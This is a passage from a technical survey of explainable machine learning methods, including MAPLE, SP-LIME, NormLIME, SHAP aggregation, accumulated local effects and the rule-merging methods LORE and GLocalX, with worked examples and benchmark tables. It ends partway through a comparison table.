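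The analyst queries the black-box model on every training input and trains the forest on the outputs. MAPLE needs no further queries because it uses the training inputs instead of altered copies of them.

### From shared leaves to weights

Each tree in the forest places the explained input x in one of its leaves, along with some of the training points. Let c_k(x_i, x) be 1 if training point x_i is in the same leaf of tree k as x, and 0 otherwise. Let n_k(x) be the number of training points in that leaf. With K trees, the weight of x_i is

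w(x_i, x) = (1/K) · Σ c_k(x_i, x) / n_k(x), with the sum running over all K trees

Suppose the forest has three trees, and x falls in leaves with 4, 5 and 10 training points. A point that shares the first two leaves with x but not the third has a weight of (1/4 + 1/5)/3 = 0.15. A point that shares only the third has a weight of (1/10)/3 = 0.033, and a point that shares none has a weight of 0. Sharing a smaller leaf adds more weight because a point has to resemble x more closely to end up in one.

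The weights add up to 1, and a forest's prediction is essentially the weighted average of the outputs. The match is not exact if each tree is trained on a random resample, in which some points appear several times and others not at all. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) describes a later version of the weights, RF-GAP, which counts each point as many times as it appears in the tree's sample and so reproduces the forest's predictions.

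A tree splits where a split helps predict the output, so the neighbourhood is narrow along features that affect the output and wide along the others. Suppose the black-box model is x² again, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, and three trees place 0.8 in leaves that run from 0.7 to 0.95, from 0.65 to 0.85 and from 0.75 to 1. The weighted line has a slope of 1.65, close to the true slope of 1.6. Adding a hundred columns that don't affect the model's output would not change this as long as the trees don't split on them, whereas LIME's default kernel widens with every column. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses MAPLE to illustrate that locality is a modelling assumption and not just a matter of geometry.

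The explanation also changes more gradually than it would with one tree. When an input crosses a boundary in one of 200 trees, at most 0.5% of the total weight moves to other training points.

### Selecting features and fitting the line

MAPLE uses only the first split of each tree to choose features. To score a feature, it takes all the trees that split on that feature first and adds up how much those splits reduce the spread of the outputs. If two trees split first on income and reduce the spread by 0.30 and 0.25, and a third splits first on age and reduces it by 0.10, income scores 0.55 and age scores 0.10. MAPLE then ranks the features by score, tries the top one, the top two and so on, and keeps the number of features, d, that gives the most accurate predictions on held-out data.

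It then solves a weighted least-squares problem:

β(x) = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Z contains the selected features of the training points and a column of ones for the intercept, W has the weights w(x_i, x) on its diagonal, and y contains the black-box model's outputs. The coefficients β(x) are the explanation. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) describes this step as ridge regression, whose penalty helps when the neighbourhood contains few points relative to the number of features.

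The weights differ from input to input, but every explanation uses the same list of features, so a feature that matters only to a small group of applicants may be missing from their explanations. Root splits can also miss interactions. If the output is x₁x₂ and both features are spread evenly around zero, splitting on either one leaves the average output at zero on both sides, so neither scores better than an irrelevant feature. The theoretical guarantee for this kind of selection assumes an additive model, in which no feature's effect depends on another. As future work, Plumb and colleagues suggest scoring the splits along the paths the explained input takes through the trees.

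MAPLE also does not limit the length of an explanation. When Plumb and colleagues trained it on true labels, it kept about 6 of 70 features on a music dataset but 54 of 103 on a dataset about communities, and few people could use an explanation with 54 coefficients.

### Scoring the explanation at perturbed inputs

Plumb and colleagues test explanations by neighbourhood fidelity, which is the surrogate's mean squared error near x, averaged over the test inputs. They draw the perturbed inputs from a normal distribution centred on x, with a standard deviation σ that is unrelated to LIME's kernel width. They call the measure "causal" because it concerns how the model's output responds when someone changes the input. An analyst can find this out by experiment, even if the model has learned nothing about causes in the world.

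If a test compares the surrogate with f only at x, an explanation can get a perfect score by setting every coefficient to zero and the intercept to f(x). For x² at 0.8, this empty explanation is the constant 0.64. The tangent, 0.64 + 1.6(z − 0.8), is also exact at 0.8, so both get the same score. On perturbed inputs with σ = 0.1, the root mean squared error is 0.161 for the constant and 0.017 for the tangent.

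A comparison in *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) shows the same weakness in practice. It scored four methods at the explained input on twelve regression datasets. One of them, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from the features. These contributions add up to the prediction by construction, so SHAP had an error of exactly zero on every dataset, whether or not the contributions were right.

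### The comparison with LIME

Plumb and colleagues explained a support vector regression, the version of a support vector machine that predicts numbers, on eight public datasets. They standardised all the variables and drew five perturbed inputs around each test input. The table gives the root mean squared error at σ = 0.1, averaged over 25 trials.

| Dataset | Features | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
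| Autompgs | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
| Winequality-red | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 |

MAPLE was more accurate than LIME on every dataset except Crimes, where the difference was not statistically significant. Its error was 30% to 47% lower on the five datasets with at most 15 features, but only 7% lower on Music and 4% lower on Communities. Part of MAPLE's lead may come from LIME's default kernel width, which is 2.1 with eight features, far larger than the perturbations in this test.

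At σ = 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red, while LIME was significantly better on the three datasets with the most features, Music, Communities and Crimes. Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions. At that value, 95% of a feature's perturbed values span about one sixth of its typical range, and the perturbed points get farther from x with every added feature.

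That objection is only partly convincing, because the distance between rows also grows with the number of features. If the features are independent, an input perturbed at σ = 0.25 is about 18% as far from x as another row typically is, whether there are 8 features or 103.

The reversal may also say something about the coefficients. If the black-box model is roughly linear around x, the mean squared error of an explanation is

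(error at x)² + σ² · (sum of the squared errors in the slopes)

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.25 multiplies the second term by 6.25 and leaves the first unchanged. On the Music and Communities datasets, MAPLE did better than LIME at σ = 0.1 but worse at σ = 0.25. If the approximation holds, MAPLE must have matched the output at x more closely, while LIME had the more accurate slopes. Users read the slopes, so LIME may have given the better explanations on those two datasets even at σ = 0.1.

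An analyst can also avoid the black-box model by training MAPLE on the true labels and using its predictions. Used this way, MAPLE was at least as accurate as a random forest on every dataset but Music. Its linear models described its predictions better than LIME did, with an error of 0.042 compared with LIME's 0.178 on Autompgs at σ = 0.1.

### Finding steps that a local line misses

A line describes a step badly, however the neighbourhood is chosen. Suppose the output is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, and the explained input is 0.45. If the neighbourhood includes every point from 0.35 to 0.55, the fitted line has a slope of 5.6 and predicts 0.25 at 0.45, where the true output is 0. In MAPLE's forest, by contrast, nearly all the trees split at 0.5, so the points that share a leaf with 0.45 all lie below the step and have an output of 0. MAPLE therefore reports a slope of zero, although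 raising x by 0.06 would change the output from 0 to 1.

A coefficient of zero can therefore mean the feature has no effect or the trees have split the data at a step. Plumb and colleagues distinguish the two cases by checking where the heavily weighted training points lie. In this example, those points might be spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, with an average of 0.25, well to the left of the input being explained. When the neighbourhood is this lopsided, there may be a step nearby.

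If the neighbourhood is not lopsided, the analyst can vary the feature across its whole range and plot the neighbourhood at each value. Around a step at 0.5, the neighbourhood barely changes as the input approaches the step, then jumps to the other side.

Plumb and colleagues tried this on three artificial functions: a straight line, a smooth step that is steep only in the middle, and an abrupt step. Each dataset had 200 points with five features. Only the first feature affected the output, which also included some noise. They trained a random forest as the black-box model, explained it with MAPLE and plotted the first feature of the 20 training points with the largest weights.

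For the straight line, the neighbourhoods had roughly equal widths, were centred on the input except near the ends of the range, and moved smoothly as the input changed. For the abrupt step function, they were wide and off-centre, with almost no overlap between those on opposite sides of a jump. The smooth step gave a wide range for each flat part and a narrow one between them at 0.5. A feature with no effect had neighbourhoods that looked like the full dataset, which distinguishes it from a feature with a step.

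These plots make a zero coefficient easier to interpret, but the test was easy because only one feature mattered and the black-box model was itself a forest. The method has no numerical threshold for calling a neighbourhood lopsided, and uneven data can make a neighbourhood lopsided even where the model has no step. If most applicants earn less than 30 and only a few earn more, the neighbourhood of someone earning 30 will probably contain more lower incomes than higher ones. The analyst can check a suspected step by querying the black-box model on both sides of it.

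### Later comparisons

MAPLE had mixed results in two later comparisons. In one, by Radulovic and colleagues (journal version 2025), the black-box model was a neural network. MAPLE had a lower error at the explained input than LIME on all twelve datasets, with an average of 0.02 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.10 for LIME. However, its explanations were the longest. On a dataset about superconductors, it used all 81 features, while the researchers' own method, BELLA, used about 14.

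They also measured how similar the coefficients were for neighbouring inputs, a form of coherence. On a scale from 0 to 1, MAPLE had the lowest average, 0.66, compared with 0.75 for LIME and 0.85 for BELLA, which looks for a large neighbourhood that one linear model can describe. MAPLE's score is probably somewhat too low. The measure divides each change in a coefficient by the coefficient's size, so a change from 0.01 to −0.01 counts as complete disagreement, and long explanations contain many coefficients this small.

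Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, explained neural networks on 16 datasets whose features they recoded as yes-or-no columns. They measured the average error over copies of each input with about 27% of the columns flipped. LIME had the lower error on the ten datasets with at most 69 columns, and MAPLE had the lower error on the six with at least 149. This is the opposite of the pattern that Plumb and colleagues found at σ = 0.25, but here LIME could use only five coefficients, while MAPLE used an average of 598 on the largest dataset.

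On a dataset of medical charges, MAPLE returned the empty explanation, a constant that uses no features. This was the only dataset on which it always matched the network's prediction at the explained input. Its error on the altered copies was 0.013, compared with 0.001 for LIME.

The setup also removed much of what distinguishes MAPLE. Koriche and colleagues gave every method the same 5,000 altered copies of the input, so the forest learned from one neighbourhood instead of the whole dataset. The forest could only narrow a region that was already local, while the score counted every part of that region equally. Refitting the forest for each input would explain why MAPLE took up to 57.7 seconds per explanation in this study but about 0.02 seconds or less in Radulovic and colleagues' tests.

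## Selecting or averaging local explanations to describe the whole model

LIME and MAPLE explain one prediction at a time, but an analyst who has to approve a model needs to know how it behaves in general. One option is to explain many predictions, then either select a few explanations to read or average them all. Both approaches take a lot of computation. LIME needed about three seconds per explanation for a large random forest, and at that rate explaining 10,000 inputs takes about eight hours. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* aims to reduce this computation time.

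### How SP-LIME picks explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues pair LIME with a selection method called SP-LIME, short for "submodular pick". The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. SP-LIME runs LIME on every input in a dataset and puts the results in a matrix W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of input i, or zero if that explanation doesn't use the feature. For text, the importance of feature j is the square root of its column sum:

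I_j = √(Σ W_ij), with the sum running over all inputs i

A word that helps to explain many documents therefore scores higher than a word that appears in one explanation.

"Coverage" has a special meaning in SP-LIME. It is the total importance of the features in the selected explanations, and not the share of inputs to which those explanations apply. For a set V of selected explanations,

c(V) = Σ I_j, with the sum running over the features that at least one explanation in V uses

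Finding the set with the highest coverage is intractable for large datasets, so SP-LIME selects greedily. At each step it adds the explanation that raises c(V) the most, until it has used up the budget.

For example, three explanations might use features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, with every weight equal to 1. Feature 2 then has a column sum of 2 and an importance of 1.41. The other four features each have an importance of 1, so the total importance is 5.41.

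| Explanation | Coverage alone | Gain once {1, 2} is in the set |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2.41 | – |
| {2, 3} | 2.41 | 1 |
| {4, 5} | 2 | 2 |

With a budget of two, greedy selection first picks {1, 2}, which ties with {2, 3}, and then {4, 5}. This pair scores 4.41 out of 5.41, missing only feature 3, and no other pair scores higher.

Greedy selection can also miss the best set. If three explanations use features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, it picks {2, 3} first, because features 2 and 3 are the most important, then adds one of the others and ends with a coverage of 3.83. Picking {1, 2} and {3, 4} would give 4.83. However, coverage is submodular, which means that an explanation never adds more coverage to a set than it would add to a part of that set. Greedy selection therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible within the budget.

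That guarantee concerns which features the user sees, not how well the user will understand their effects. A feature counts as covered once any selected explanation uses it, however small its weight. If a higher income raises the predicted risk for some applicants and lowers it for others, one explanation that uses income is enough to cover it, and also showing the opposite effect does not increase income's contribution to SP-LIME's coverage score.

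The method also needs each column to mean the same thing in every row. This holds for text, where each column stands for a word, but not for images, where the seventh patch of one photograph is unrelated to the seventh patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by features such as colour histograms, but leave this to future work.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME in the simulation that omitted the kernel method. They added ten artificial features to the review data. In the training and validation sets, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could learn to rely on it. In the test set, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of both classes, so it was useless there. They then trained pairs of random forests until the forests in a pair had almost the same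 validation accuracy but differed by at least 5% in test accuracy.

A simulated user read B explanations for each forest and marked any artificial features as untrustworthy. The user then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, LIME with SP-LIME's selection found the better forest most often. It did far better than LIME with randomly chosen inputs when the user saw only a few explanations. The set-up suits SP-LIME because this user recognises every artificial feature on sight and benefits from seeing as many different features as possible.

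In the next study, crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning had to choose between two versions of the classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism. One was the original, which relied on words such as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues trained the other after removing many of the misleading words from the training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
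|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. Each worker saw explanations of six documents, with six words per explanation, for both classifiers side by side. The explanations came either from LIME or from the greedy method that deletes words until the label changes, and the documents were chosen either by SP-LIME's procedure or at random. Each of the four settings had 100 workers, and in all four they were good at identifying the better classifier. They did much better with selected documents than with random ones, and better with LIME than with the greedy method. However, the experiment used only one pair of classifiers, and the worse classifier's main fault was easy to spot because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion.

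In a third study, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each of 10 people read 10 explanations of 10 words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words, which gave 10 new classifiers. Five more people then repeated the process for each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a final round gave 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, more so with SP-LIME's selection than with random documents. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could produce an improved classifier in under 11 minutes of work.

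Workers removed an average of 200 words along each three-round path with SP-LIME and 157 with random documents. Since a path shows at most 300 words, they rejected at least two thirds of the words they saw with SP-LIME. They also largely agreed on which words to remove, with 174 of the 200 marked by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. Part of SP-LIME's advantage probably comes from repeating fewer words, which gives workers more to delete in the same time.

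A smaller study shows that hand-picked examples can help people spot a model's fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no control group, and answering the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious. The researchers also knew the fault beforehand and chose photographs that would expose it, which an analyst checking an unfamiliar model can't do.

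### Which explanation applies to a new input

A selected set of explanations gives the user no rule for interpreting an input outside it. In the first example, a new document might contain words 2 and 4. One selected explanation gives a weight for word 2 and the other gives a weight for word 4, but neither includes a boundary for the documents it describes. The user could use the explanation of the most similar document, but LIME measured that explanation's fidelity only on altered copies of the document it explains. MAPLE partly solves this, because its forest shows which training points count as neighbours of the new input. *ExSum* (2022) criticises the "informal model understanding" that people derive from a few local explanations and proposes metrics for assessing it.

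An analyst can instead select local surrogates by how well they cover the inputs, in the usual sense of coverage. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2022) does this with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each candidate surrogate has a variable that equals 1 if it is in the final set and 0 if not. The program's settings determine how much fidelity the user gives up to increase coverage.

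A simple program of this kind would maximise coverage subject to a minimum fidelity and a maximum number of surrogates. Suppose there are 100 inputs and three candidate surrogates, and the user wants two of them. Surrogate A covers 40 inputs and matches the black-box model on 39. Surrogate B covers 40 of the remaining 60 and matches on 38. Surrogate C covers all 60 and matches on 45. A and B together cover 80 inputs with a fidelity of 96%, while A and C cover all 100 with a fidelity of 84%. The program selects A and B if the user requires a fidelity of 90%, and A and C if 80% is enough.

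To count covered inputs, the program needs a definition of where each surrogate applies, so the result includes the matching rule that SP-LIME lacks. It may still need a way to settle disagreements where two regions overlap, as B and C do. The search can also be much harder than in this example, since there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 surrogates from 50. A solver can rule out most of them without checking each one, but its running time may grow quickly with the number of candidates.

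Li and colleagues tested their method on healthcare data and report higher fidelity and coverage than existing ways of aggregating local surrogates. Compared with global surrogates, the largest gain was on tasks with more than two classes, where fidelity rose from 70% to 90%. The benefit also depends on coverage, because a global surrogate labels every input. If the 90% refers only to inputs the aggregate covers, the aggregate has to cover more than 78% of all inputs to match more of the black-box model's labels than a global surrogate with 70% fidelity.

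*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) also uses selected local explanations as a surrogate. It reduces a large set of them to a small "proxy set" of simple models that can explain the whole black-box model.

### What an average discards

Averaging uses every explanation, so the result doesn't depend on which ones the user sees. But it can remove the information that made the explanations useful. For the black-box model x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the local slope is 2x. The negative slopes on the left cancel the positive ones on the right, so the average is 0. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 1. The table compares x² with two other functions on the same interval.

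| Black-box model | Average slope | Average absolute slope | Accumulated slopes, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | x |
| \|x\| | 0 | 1 | \|x\| − 0.5 |
| x² | 0 | 1 | x² − 0.333 |

The average absolute slope can't distinguish the three functions, and the average slope can't distinguish the last two. The final column recovers all three, up to a constant, because it uses the location of each slope. For x², adding up the slopes from −1 to x gives x² − 1. Subtracting this curve's average, −0.667, centres it on zero and gives x² − 0.333.

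### NormLIME

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, average absolute weights in a way that differs from SP-LIME's importance score. For each feature, they use only the explanations that give it a non-zero weight, and they count a weight for more if it makes up a large part of its explanation. If w_ij is the weight of feature j in explanation i, its score is

S_j = average of |w_ij| · (|w_ij| / Σ_k |w_ik|), over the explanations i that use feature j

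where the sum runs over all the features in explanation i. Suppose that the absolute weights in each of 100 explanations add up to 1. A feature that appears once, with a weight of 0.8, scores 0.64. A feature that appears in the other 99, always with a weight of 0.5, scores only 0.25. SP-LIME would rank them the other way round, with scores of 0.89 and 7.04. NormLIME therefore reveals how strong a feature is when it matters but not how often it matters.

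An analyst can also compute the score separately for each class, using only explanations of inputs that the black-box model assigns to that class. Ahern and colleagues did this for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.04% accuracy, and drew the scores as an image of each digit. In a survey, participants chose which of four such images best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a digit from the other nine. Across 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME received 438, and two methods based on averaged gradients, VarGrad and SmoothGrad, received 151 and 132. The researchers calculated LIME's scores as the square root of the sum of squared weights, which isn't the formula in the original LIME paper.

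The participants judged how well an image fitted their own idea of a digit, but a network may use quite different pixels. Ahern and colleagues acknowledged that visual inspection may not be enough and added a second test. They ranked the pixels with each method, removed the lowest-ranked ones and retrained the network. With either NormLIME's or SHAP's ranking, they could remove half the pixels without raising the error. When they removed 60% or more, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME.

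NormLIME had a clearer lead when ranking the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Accuracy rose to 99.31% with 30% of these outputs removed, and with 90% removed the error rose by 0.45 points, compared with 0.6 for LIME. But retraining tests whether the remaining features are enough for the task. A new network can learn to use them even if the original one ignored them, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original network.

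### Averaged SHAP values and the φ-table

The most familiar average of this kind is the mean absolute SHAP value. If φ_ij is the contribution of feature j to the prediction for input i, the importance of the feature over m inputs is

I_j = (1/m) · Σ |φ_ij|

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) calls such scores "makeshift" global attributions because they come from methods that weren't designed to describe a whole model. Scott Lundberg, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP.

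For x², the SHAP value of the only feature at x is x² − 0.333, the same curve that the accumulated slopes gave. A plot of the individual values against x would show the whole parabola. From the mean absolute value, 0.257, a reader can tell that x matters but not whether raising it increases or decreases the output.

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a table for regression models that adds a direction to each feature's importance. The method ranks the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keeps the top few. It then puts the features and the black-box model's outputs on a common scale and fits one linear regression to those outputs. For each feature, the table lists the SHAP importance next to the regression coefficient and its confidence interval. It also gives the regression's fidelity to the black-box model (R²) and how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples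 the inputs and refits the regression.

Kim and colleagues use a function with a squared term to prove that importance and direction can fail to match. Similarly, the φ-table for x² would show an importance of 0.257 and a coefficient of 0. Its fidelity would also be 0, indicating that the flat line does not describe the model.

They tested the table on random forests trained on seven datasets, including these three:

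| Dataset | Selected features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Average change in coefficients on resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 100% | 0.976 | 1% |
| California Housing | 88% | 0.796 | 65% |
| Bike Sharing | 64% | 0.398 | 13% |

A direction is "clear" if the confidence interval excludes zero. The power plant model is nearly linear, so one set of coefficients describes it well. On the housing data, the regression fits fairly well, but its coefficients depend heavily on which inputs the analyst samples. The bike-sharing regression has steadier coefficients but doesn't explain 60% of the variation in the forest's output, so it would be a poor guide to any single prediction.

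The confidence intervals don't account for the earlier step of choosing features by SHAP value, as Kim and colleagues point out. They also shrink as the analyst adds inputs, so with enough data almost any coefficient other than zero will have a clear direction. A narrow interval means the best straight-line fit is known precisely, but the model itself may still be far from linear.

### Accumulated local effects

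Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, keeps the curve instead of reducing it to a number. His method, accumulated local effects (ALE), applies the calculation in the last column of the slope table to models with many features. It divides the range of feature j into K intervals, usually with equal numbers of training rows. For every row in an interval, the analyst queries the black-box model twice, once with feature j at the upper end of the interval and once at the lower end, leaving the other features as they are. The average difference is the local effect in that interval, and adding up the effects gives the curve:

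A_j(x) = Σ over intervals k up to the one containing x of (1/n_k) · Σ [f(z_k, rest of row i) − f(z_{k−1}, rest of row i)]

The inner sum runs over the n_k rows in interval k, from z_{k−1} to z_k. A final step subtracts the average of A_j over the data. For x² with four equal intervals, the differences are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The running totals are −0.75, −1, −0.75 and 0, which equal x² − 1 at the upper end of each interval.

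Taking differences within a row separates the effects of correlated features. In one of Apley's examples, the true function is x₁ + x₂² and the two features are almost equal in every row. Averaging the outputs of the rows near each value of x₁ would give a curve close to x₁ + x₁², whose slope at x₁ = 0.8 is 2.6 instead of the correct 1. ALE changes x₁ while holding x₂ fixed, so the term x₂² is the same in both queries and cancels.

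An older method, the partial dependence plot, sets x₁ to a chosen value in every row of the data and averages the outputs. This also separates the effects, but it requires predictions for combinations that never occur, such as a small x₁ with a large x₂. Apley trained a tree with 100 leaves on 200 rows of this data. Its predictions for such combinations were badly wrong and distorted the partial dependence plots, but the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola. He found the same pattern with neural networks fitted to 50 simulated datasets.

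ALE also needs fewer queries than partial dependence. It takes two per row for each feature, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence takes one per row for each plotted value. For the 30,162 people in Apley's census example, that is about 60,000 queries per feature, compared with 1.5 million for a partial dependence curve with 50 points. ALE is still in use. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which describes a rule-based prediction method, uses ALE with 20 intervals to plot how each continuous feature affects the predicted risk. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) turns ALE into an importance score because other scores can differ drastically when features are correlated, though like any single score, it doesn't show the shape of the curve.

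If the black-box model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, ALE recovers each function up to a constant. Adding the curves to the average output then gives an exact global surrogate, and the user can explain any new input by reading one value from each curve. This guarantee does not hold when features interact. If the output is x₁x₂ and the features are independent with an average of zero, both curves are flat, even though x₁ strongly affects the output for almost every input. If the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the curve for x₁ becomes ρ(x₁² − 1)/2 (Apley prints it without the division by 2), so the curve depends on the data as much as on the model.

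Apley defines a second kind of plot for pairs of features, which does reveal the product x₁x₂. But the 12 features in his census data form 66 pairs. He also doesn't expect people to use plots of three or more features often, because they are hard to interpret.

A simple interaction can make an ALE curve misleading for individuals. Suppose the bank approves only applicants under age 60 who earn more than 50. If 70% of the people earning around 50 are under 60, the curve for income jumps by 0.7 there. But crossing 50 changes a 40-year-old's outcome from refusal to approval, a jump of 1, and has no effect on a 65-year-old's. A rule with both conditions would give the correct outcome for both applicants, which is one reason to merge local rules instead of averaging slopes.

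## Merging local rules into one global rule set

A rule such as "if income is above 50 and age is below 60, approve" specifies which inputs it covers, unlike a list of feature weights. An analyst with one rule for each of several thousand predictions can therefore find the rules that cover the same people and combine them.

*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) proposes a "local-first" approach, which explains individual predictions and then merges those explanations into an explanation of the whole model. The approach makes three assumptions. The first is that explanations should be logical rules. The second is that the boundary between the black-box model's classes may be complicated overall but is probably simple near any one input. The third is that similar inputs probably have similar explanations, which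 an algorithm can combine into more general ones.

The argument for the second assumption is that a model with a complicated boundary around every training input has probably overfitted its data. But a model that hasn't overfitted can still have complicated boundaries around some inputs, or simple diagonal ones, and rules describe both poorly.

### How LORE finds a rule for one prediction

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which supplies most of the local rules in this line of work. LORE generates records around the explained input x with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps those with the best scores. The scores depend on the records' distance from x and on the mix of labels among them, so the records should fall on both sides of the class boundary.

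LORE labels these records with the black-box model and fits a decision tree to them. The explanation is the path that x follows through the tree. LORE also returns counterfactual rules, which describe small changes to x that would change its label.

Pedreschi and colleagues show LORE's explanation for one applicant in a German credit dataset. Its rule gives decision 0 to applicants with a credit amount of at most 836, their own home, no other debtors and a credit history marked "critical account". In one counterfactual rule, the amount is above 836 and the decision changes to 1. Anchors, another local rule method, explained the same prediction by the critical account and a loan duration of at most 18 months. The two rules share only the critical account condition, so what a merged rule set contains can depend on which local method supplied the rules.

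Pedreschi and colleagues combine the rules by repeatedly merging the two most similar explanations until one remains. The merges form a binary tree called a dendrogram. Cutting it at different heights gives rule sets of different sizes, and the analyst keeps the one that best balances fidelity and simplicity. In a first test on a random forest trained on Compas, this reduced about 600 rules to about 50, with fidelity comparable to that of the full collection and of a directly fitted tree.

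### How GLocalX merges two rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, turned the proposal into a full algorithm. GLocalX starts with each local rule as its own rule set and measures the similarity of two sets A and B by the inputs they both cover:

similarity(A, B) = |covered by A and B| / |covered by A or B|

GLocalX tries to merge the most similar pair of rule sets first. If two rules in the pair cover the same input and give it the same label, it joins them. For a feature that both rules restrict, the joined rule's range includes both original ranges. If only one rule restricts a feature, the joined rule drops that condition.

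Suppose a bank's model approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is higher than the amount requested. The bank has 1,000 applicants, with incomes and loans spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100 (in thousands). One local rule approves incomes above 40 with loans below 40, and another approves incomes above 60 with loans below 60. Each covers 240 applicants, 160 of whom satisfy both rules, so the similarity is 160/320 = 0.5. Joining the two rules gives "income above 40 and loan below 60".

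| Rules | Applicants covered | Share the model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 40, loan below 40 | 240 | 100% |
| Income above 60, loan below 60 | 240 | 100% |
| Both rules, kept separate | 320 | 100% |
| Joined rule | 360 | 94.4% |

The joined rule covers 40 more applicants, all with incomes and loans between 40 and 60. The model approves only half of them.

GLocalX then accepts the merge if its Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, is no worse than that of the two separate sets. Setzu and colleagues measure fit by the rules' fidelity and complexity by the average number of conditions per rule.

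In the example, every rule has two conditions, so whether GLocalX accepts the merge depends only on fidelity. If applicants outside the rules count as refused, the separate rules and the joined rule each reproduce 820 of the model's 1,000 decisions, and GLocalX accepts the merge. If fidelity is measured only on applicants the rules cover, merging lowers it from 100% to 94.4%, and GLocalX rejects the merge. Average rule length is an odd measure of complexity here, because a hundred rules with two conditions each get the same score as a single rule with two conditions.

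The decision can also depend on chance, because GLocalX performs each merge on a random batch of data, which had 128 rows in the experiments. In the example, only about five of those rows would come from the 40 applicants who determine the decision.

Rules with an adjustable number in them, which Pedreschi and colleagues suggest, could avoid the errors. Here, such a rule would be "income above a and loan below a, for some a between 40 and 60". It covers 340 applicants, and the model approves them all. GLocalX's rules can't express this, because each condition concerns a single feature.

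### What happens when rules conflict

If two rules give different labels to the same input, GLocalX keeps the one with the higher fidelity and trims the other. Suppose the joined rule conflicts with a rule that refuses applicants with incomes below 50 and loans above 50. The refusal rule covers 250 applicants and labels them all correctly. The two rules give different labels to 10 applicants, who have incomes between 40 and 50 and loans between 50 and 60.

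GLocalX subtracts the refusal rule's range from the approval rule's range on each feature separately. This leaves "income of at least 50 and loan of at most 50", which covers 250 applicants instead of 360. The two rules conflicted on only 10 applicants, but the subtraction removes 110 from the approval rule, including all 20 it wrongly approved and 90 it correctly approved.

After the last merge, GLocalX discards the rules with the lowest fidelity. If several of the remaining rules cover an input, the most accurate one determines its label. Inputs that no rule covers get the majority label.

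For a random forest trained on Compas, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, with a fidelity of about 87%. Three of the six cover only people whom the other rules already cover. For example, one rule predicts reoffending for people with fewer than two prior offences and a past time in prison below 8, but another predicts it for everyone with a past time in prison below 8, so the narrower rule can matter only when rules conflict.

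The six rules are also hard to interpret. One predicts that men under 45 with four or more prior offences will not reoffend, but the people covered by the "reoffending" rules had 9.9 prior offences on average, compared with 2.8 for those covered by the other rules, so some of the printed labels may be reversed. None of the rules includes race, but 70% of the people covered by the reoffending rules were African American, compared with 50% of those covered by the others.

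### GLocalX compared with a directly fitted tree

Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with the unmerged local rules and with two decision trees, one with no depth limit and one with a maximum depth of four. The trees were fitted to the black-box model's labels for the same rows that LORE had explained. The table gives fidelity on held-out data, with the reported number of rules in brackets. Diva is a dataset about tax fraud in Italy.

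| Data and black-box model | GLocalX | Full tree | Depth-four tree | Unmerged local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 91.7% (1,068) | 90.8% (28) | 88.0% |
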